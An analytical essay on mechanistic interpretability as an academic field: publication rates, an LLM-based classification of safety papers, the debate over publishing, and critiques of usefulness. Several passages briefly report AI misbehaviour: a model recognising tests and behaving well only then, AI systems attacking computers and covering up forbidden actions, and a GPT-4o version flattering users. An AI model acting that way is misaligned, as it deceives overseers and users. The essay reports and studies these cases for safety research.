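Graph neural networks are a discouraging precedent for mechanistic interpretability. ICLR accepted papers in its area for graphs and geometry at a rate 4.9 percentage points above the conference average in 2024, but 5.9 points below it in 2026. A student who chose the area in 2024 because it looked easy to publish in would have found it harder than average well before finishing a PhD. Xu and colleagues can't tell whether the papers got worse or the reviewers lost interest.

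The largest employers have already changed what they want from interpretability. Google DeepMind, for example, partly retreated from mechanistic work. In December 2025 Nanda added a note to the 2025 guide saying he was pessimistic about ambitious attempts to reverse engineer models and recommending a more pragmatic approach. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more promising. Anthropic was already building monitors on these tools, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

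Eighteen months is less than a third of a five-year PhD, so a student who starts in 2027 and plans a thesis around what Anthropic wants now will graduate after several changes of priority. This doesn't mean the jobs are disappearing, because Anthropic is redirecting its team rather than closing it. Someone who has learned to test claims about activations with careful interventions would also be useful for work on monitors, but a student whose only expertise is tracing circuits by hand in GPT-2 has more reason to worry.

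Universities change direction more slowly than companies, which gives academics some protection. A new professor of interpretability will probably still be looking for PhD students in 2030, regardless of Anthropic's research priorities by then. But those students will need jobs, and there are far fewer faculty posts than graduates. An academic career in the subject therefore depends partly on whether companies keep hiring people trained in it.

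## Whether publishing on interpretability amounted to working on safety

The paper counts show that academics published on interpretability. They are much weaker evidence that academics meant this as safety work or that it reduced the risk from AI, because they measure how many papers were written on the subject, not why they were written or how they were later used. Publishing on interpretability could help an academic's career even if the work did little for safety.

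### What abstracts reveal about motives

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro, scored how central safety was to each paper in order to study whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. It found that the research hardly does. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract and none mentions a Black community by name.

To find this out, they had to classify nearly everything that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. They did it in two steps:

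1. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or everything else. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety when unsure. This produced 3,172 candidates for safety.
2. A related model read the candidates again and scored how central the safety concern was to each: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as any other, 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1, which left the 2,182.

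By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Silva and Oduro add that safety "became more committed as it grew". They attach no figure to this remark, but they probably mean that a larger share of the candidates passed the second step. In every year, the confirmed papers' share of all accepted papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the candidates' share. The proportion that passed was therefore roughly

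2020: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5 to 2) ≈ 20 to 25%

2025: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.5 to 2) ≈ 76 to 81%

A steady error in the first step could explain this large apparent rise in commitment. If the model wrongly picked up about 1.5% of all papers every year, the proportion that passed would rise once there were more real safety papers, even if no author became more committed.

The score is also the least reliable label in the study. When a second model repeated the scoring on a sample, the two agreed on whether a paper passed 85% of the time. Most papers pass, however, so two models would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

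κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported value of 0.46 implies that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. Another measure, less sensitive to lopsided labels, gave 0.79. One of the researchers also checked the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original model on 29. The score is therefore usable for broad trends but not reliable enough for much more.

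A more basic problem for interpretability is that the study can identify the papers (there are 761) but not which of their authors cared about safety. Silva and Oduro told the models to count interpretability as safety if it gave general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model under study was a toy. A paper on how a small network keeps track of an Othello board would probably qualify, even if its authors had never thought about dangerous AI. It could even score 3, since understanding a model is its main goal.

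Even without interpretability and the closely related subject of monitoring, the number of safety papers rose from 15 in 2020 to about 865 in 2025.

Motives can't be inferred from the study's other labels either. Only 2% of the interpretability abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 22% for red-teaming. But that label excluded catastrophic risk, which most people who came to interpretability through AI safety worry about. The totals also depend heavily on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition, and of 1,882 papers they called safety, the first step of Silva and Oduro's classification put only 27% in the safety class.

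*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by mostly academic researchers, states that AI safety motivates many mechanistic studies. It cites examples but gives no count. Funding acknowledgments also offer some evidence of motive, though a grant from a safety charity shows the funder's aims more clearly than the researcher's. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of authors why they chose the subject.

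### The debate on whether to publish

In April 2023 two safety researchers began an online debate on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research. They argued that publishing would let more people build on the work, help newcomers get noticed, and make researchers take more care over results that strangers would read. They also thought the field especially suited academic venues, because it was less speculative than other safety work and overlapped with established fields. Hundreds of main-track papers have appeared since then, which suggests they were right about the venues.

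An academic at the University of Melbourne made the strongest case for recruiting universities. The academic argued that the people who could do interpretability research were largely the same people who could make AI more capable, and that many of them were academics and students who had to publish something. "One way or another they're going to publish," the academic wrote, so it was better that they publish on interpretability. The academic also argued that safety research could not grow by several orders of magnitude without them. These researchers, the academic conceded, would choose whatever was interesting or prestigious and would drift towards work that was useful for both safety and capabilities. To the academic, that still seemed better than the many ordinary machine learning papers that colleagues in the department were producing.

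The argument depends on what work each paper replaces. If a student studies circuits instead of making image generators faster, the argument holds even if the circuits paper does little for safety. It fails if the student would otherwise have worked on a more useful safety problem, and it doesn't apply to people who entered AI research because of interpretability. Nobody has measured how common each case is, so the argument is a plausible judgement about incentives.

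The main worry was that interpretability would speed up AI capabilities. The two researchers who began the debate described three ways this could happen:

- A finding might directly show how to build a better model.
- A finding might inspire someone who is designing one.
- Good tools might let developers find and fix a model's weaknesses faster.

Some interpretability research influenced the design of more efficient language models. In December 2022 the designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, named Anthropic's work on induction heads as an inspiration. In a standard transformer every token can attend to every earlier one, so the computation for a text of *n* tokens grows with *n*². In H3 it grows with *n* log *n*. Doubling the length of a long text therefore quadruples the computation in a transformer but only slightly more than doubles it in H3. Hyena, a later design, built on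 H3 and cited the same research.

Critics of publishing treated H3 as a warning, but *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), by the Stanford professor Christopher Potts, lists it among the field's successes. Potts was answering people who think interpretability never improves anything. An academic who wants to show that the subject is useful can welcome a paper that worries someone who wants AI to advance more slowly.

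Participants in a later discussion of H3 replied that no design of this kind had contributed to the best models. If so, the harm up to then was small, but that is limited reassurance. The researchers who began the debate expected interpretability to become more useful for safety and for capabilities together, so the lack of capability gains might only mean that it was not yet good enough to help with either. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, so several harmless papers are weak evidence that the next will be harmless. They recommended sharing the riskiest findings only with trusted people at first and publishing low-risk work widely. They considered it low-risk to publish a study that finds one more circuit, as many student projects do. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* goes further and argues that there are reasons to keep even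 interpretability research closed, though it allows that other reasons might outweigh them.

Neel Nanda disagreed, wanting a large field that included academics from outside the safety community, and accepted that some of them would be excited about making AI more capable. Nanda thought research that would be harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing, and that beginners worried far too much about publishing something harmful. Universities never adopted the cautious policy, and a PhD student who kept their best result private would have had trouble graduating.

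### What publication rewards

Recruiting academics also meant accepting their standards for judging each other's work. Orgad and colleagues argue that these standards do not reward usefulness. Reviewers can accept an interpretability paper for a new method alone, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Other machine learning research has a similar bias, but new methods there at least have to beat older ones on established benchmarks, while interpretability has few agreed tests of success.

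They propose judging a paper partly by what it lets people do outside interpretability, based on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. A claim such as "This could inform safety research" would score low on both. Most of them work on interpretability themselves, which makes their criticism of the field more credible. It is still mainly a judgement by experienced insiders, as they did not compare acceptance rates for useful and less useful papers.

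A former trader new to AI safety reached a harsher verdict in April 2026. The newcomer started with about 350 safety papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude models read and summarise the roughly 3,000 that were clearly about safety. The newcomer concluded that most were not substantive, and that their authors were playing an academic game in which novel papers bring citations, which build a reputation, which leads to a good job.

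The models summarised and tagged the 3,000 papers, but the verdict on their value was the newcomer's own impression after about a month in the field, not a finding from the data. The newcomer advised readers not to give much weight to the models' scores for each paper's novelty and applicability. The database also covers all of AI safety, not only interpretability. Anyone who wanted to test the claim could draw a random sample of the papers, hide the authors' names, and ask experienced safety researchers which ones had changed their own work.

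In October 2024 another forum post compared interpretability to the space race. The United States spent up to 4.4% of its federal budget on space in one year, and landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could believe they were exploring space while the government paid for something closer to missiles. Similarly, the post suggested that researchers who think they are making AI safe may be building tools that companies will use to improve their products.

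Commenters underneath made a different version of the argument, in which interpretability research is useful to AI companies because it trains people. An interpretability project teaches a student to run experiments on language models, which is most of what an AI company needs from a new engineer. Companies also know how to judge such work. On this view, they support interpretability partly because it supplies staff who can later move to ordinary AI development.

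Others disputed nearly every step of the argument. One pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA usually adapted existing military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. Some doubted that Anthropic or Google DeepMind supported interpretability to help recruitment, although one of these doubters thought it plausible that students chose it to build their skills. Another participant thought interpretability was popular simply because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback on whether an idea works, which many other safety problems lack. That person also thought too many people were working where progress was easy to see instead of where it was most needed.

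This argument is about motives inside companies, and the evidence on both sides is personal experience. The part about skills is easier to believe. Transferable skills helped make interpretability a fairly safe choice for PhD students, and they also make it easy to leave safety work afterwards. Records of where graduates of interpretability groups work five years later would show how many leave.

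### The value of understanding and of scrutiny

Potts has a general reply to complaints about usefulness. Number theory looked useless until modern encryption needed it, and the neural networks that now dominate AI were once ridiculed. Potts also argues that AI developers will need theories of what they are building, just as structural engineers need models of the wind. But this reply would defend almost any research. Potts lists fields that proved useful, and someone could draw up a much longer list of obscure fields that never did.

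In 2021 Geva and colleagues described the feed-forward layers of a transformer as a memory that matches keys to values. Orgad and colleagues class that paper among those that recommend no particular action, but credit it with guiding later work on locating and editing the facts stored in a model. Meng and colleagues treat a layer this way in their editing method, which they used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. A reviewer who had demanded a practical application in 2021 might have rejected the idea that made this method possible.

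Academic publishing also exposes safety research to people with no stake in it. According to Transformer, the AI safety community built its own system of training, funding and self-publishing, and many of its researchers share friends, funders and offices. Such a group can mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer cites critics who see this danger in research on scheming, the pursuit of hidden aims by AI systems. They compare it to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers hoping for a result read too much into the animals' behavior.

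Many safety researchers outside universities had little interest in having their work scrutinised. David Krueger reported in 2023 that they said they avoided academic venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The slowness of publishing was a more serious objection. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also has a poor reputation, and it got worse as reviewers handed their reviewing to chatbots.

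Even so, some of the most useful results from the academic period have been negative. AxBench, for example, compared interpretability methods with ordinary prompts. Researchers who wrote only for one another would have had less reason to run that comparison. Nobody has counted how many mistakes outside reviewers caught, so the case for outside scrutiny rests on examples like this one and on the record of peer review in other sciences.

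### Uses that have little to do with safety

Many interpretability papers were not meant to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and some have done well by other standards. Potts points to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a visualisation method to find a better image classifier. Orgad and colleagues describe a study in which researchers extracted concepts from a chess program and taught them to human players. Other researchers traced which demonstrations were harming a robot's training, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

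Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed more uses in an April 2025 essay. The law requires some decisions to be explainable, so systems that nobody can explain can't be used to make them. Models that predict DNA and protein sequences may have learned biology that scientists don't know yet, and interpretability could help extract it. Potts adds uses in linguistics and cognitive science.

These uses make paper counts a poor measure of safety work. A paper on a protein model's features counts as mechanistic interpretability but may contribute nothing to safety. Potts, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, would like to see more such work and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". If academics follow that advice, interpretability could keep growing in universities while a smaller share of it is safety work.

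### Whether it reduced risk

The best-known criticism of mechanistic interpretability is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that forecasters don't predict the weather by tracking each molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out nearly all of that information, including the rare cases in which accidents tend to happen.

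They support this with a list of disappointments:

- **Saliency maps.** A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned.
- **Single neurons.** In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences.
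- **Large models.** In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that were involved in one task. Those parts explained the behaviour less well after a slight change to the task's format.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** DeepMind found that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users typed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", and that the subject owes its popularity to Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them. The disappointing results they cite are documented, but their conclusion is a judgement based on cases chosen to support it. It is also odd that the essay counts saliency maps against mechanistic interpretability, since Chris Olah gave the field that name to distinguish it from them.

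Hendrycks also has a competing approach to promote, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. It reads activations and intervenes on them, so it fits the technical meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" even though Hendrycks contrasts the two. Many university papers on steering are closer to what he recommends than to what he attacks in the essay. He objects to explaining models from the smallest parts upwards, but he does not say that academics should stay out of interpretability.

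*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued in 2023 that most mechanistic work "isn't even aimed at being useful right now". Potts's assessment is more telling because he is enthusiastic about the field. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story in safety. His example was a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with further training and new standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic finding. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

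The evidence began to change at about the time Potts wrote. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test and still be unsafe. The study was one of the cases that influenced Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it would now try to solve safety problems directly and measure its progress by experiment.

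By December 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to investigate real incidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes cases in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, investigators often needed to know what the model was representing internally when it acted. This need is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so humans and other programs have less to check.

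This shows that a leading company finds interpretability useful for safety, but not whether, or by how much, the risk has fallen. The company has also invested in the subject for years, so it is not a neutral judge. "Understanding AI from the Inside", published a month earlier, says it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss. It also warns that a partial or mistaken explanation could make people too confident in a model.

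The universities' share of the credit is harder to establish. Unlike academics, Anthropic's investigators have access to Claude's activations, but some of the methods they could use, such as probing, came from universities. To find out how much academic publishing contributed, someone would have to list the published methods behind companies' tools and count the problems those tools caught that ordinary testing had missed.
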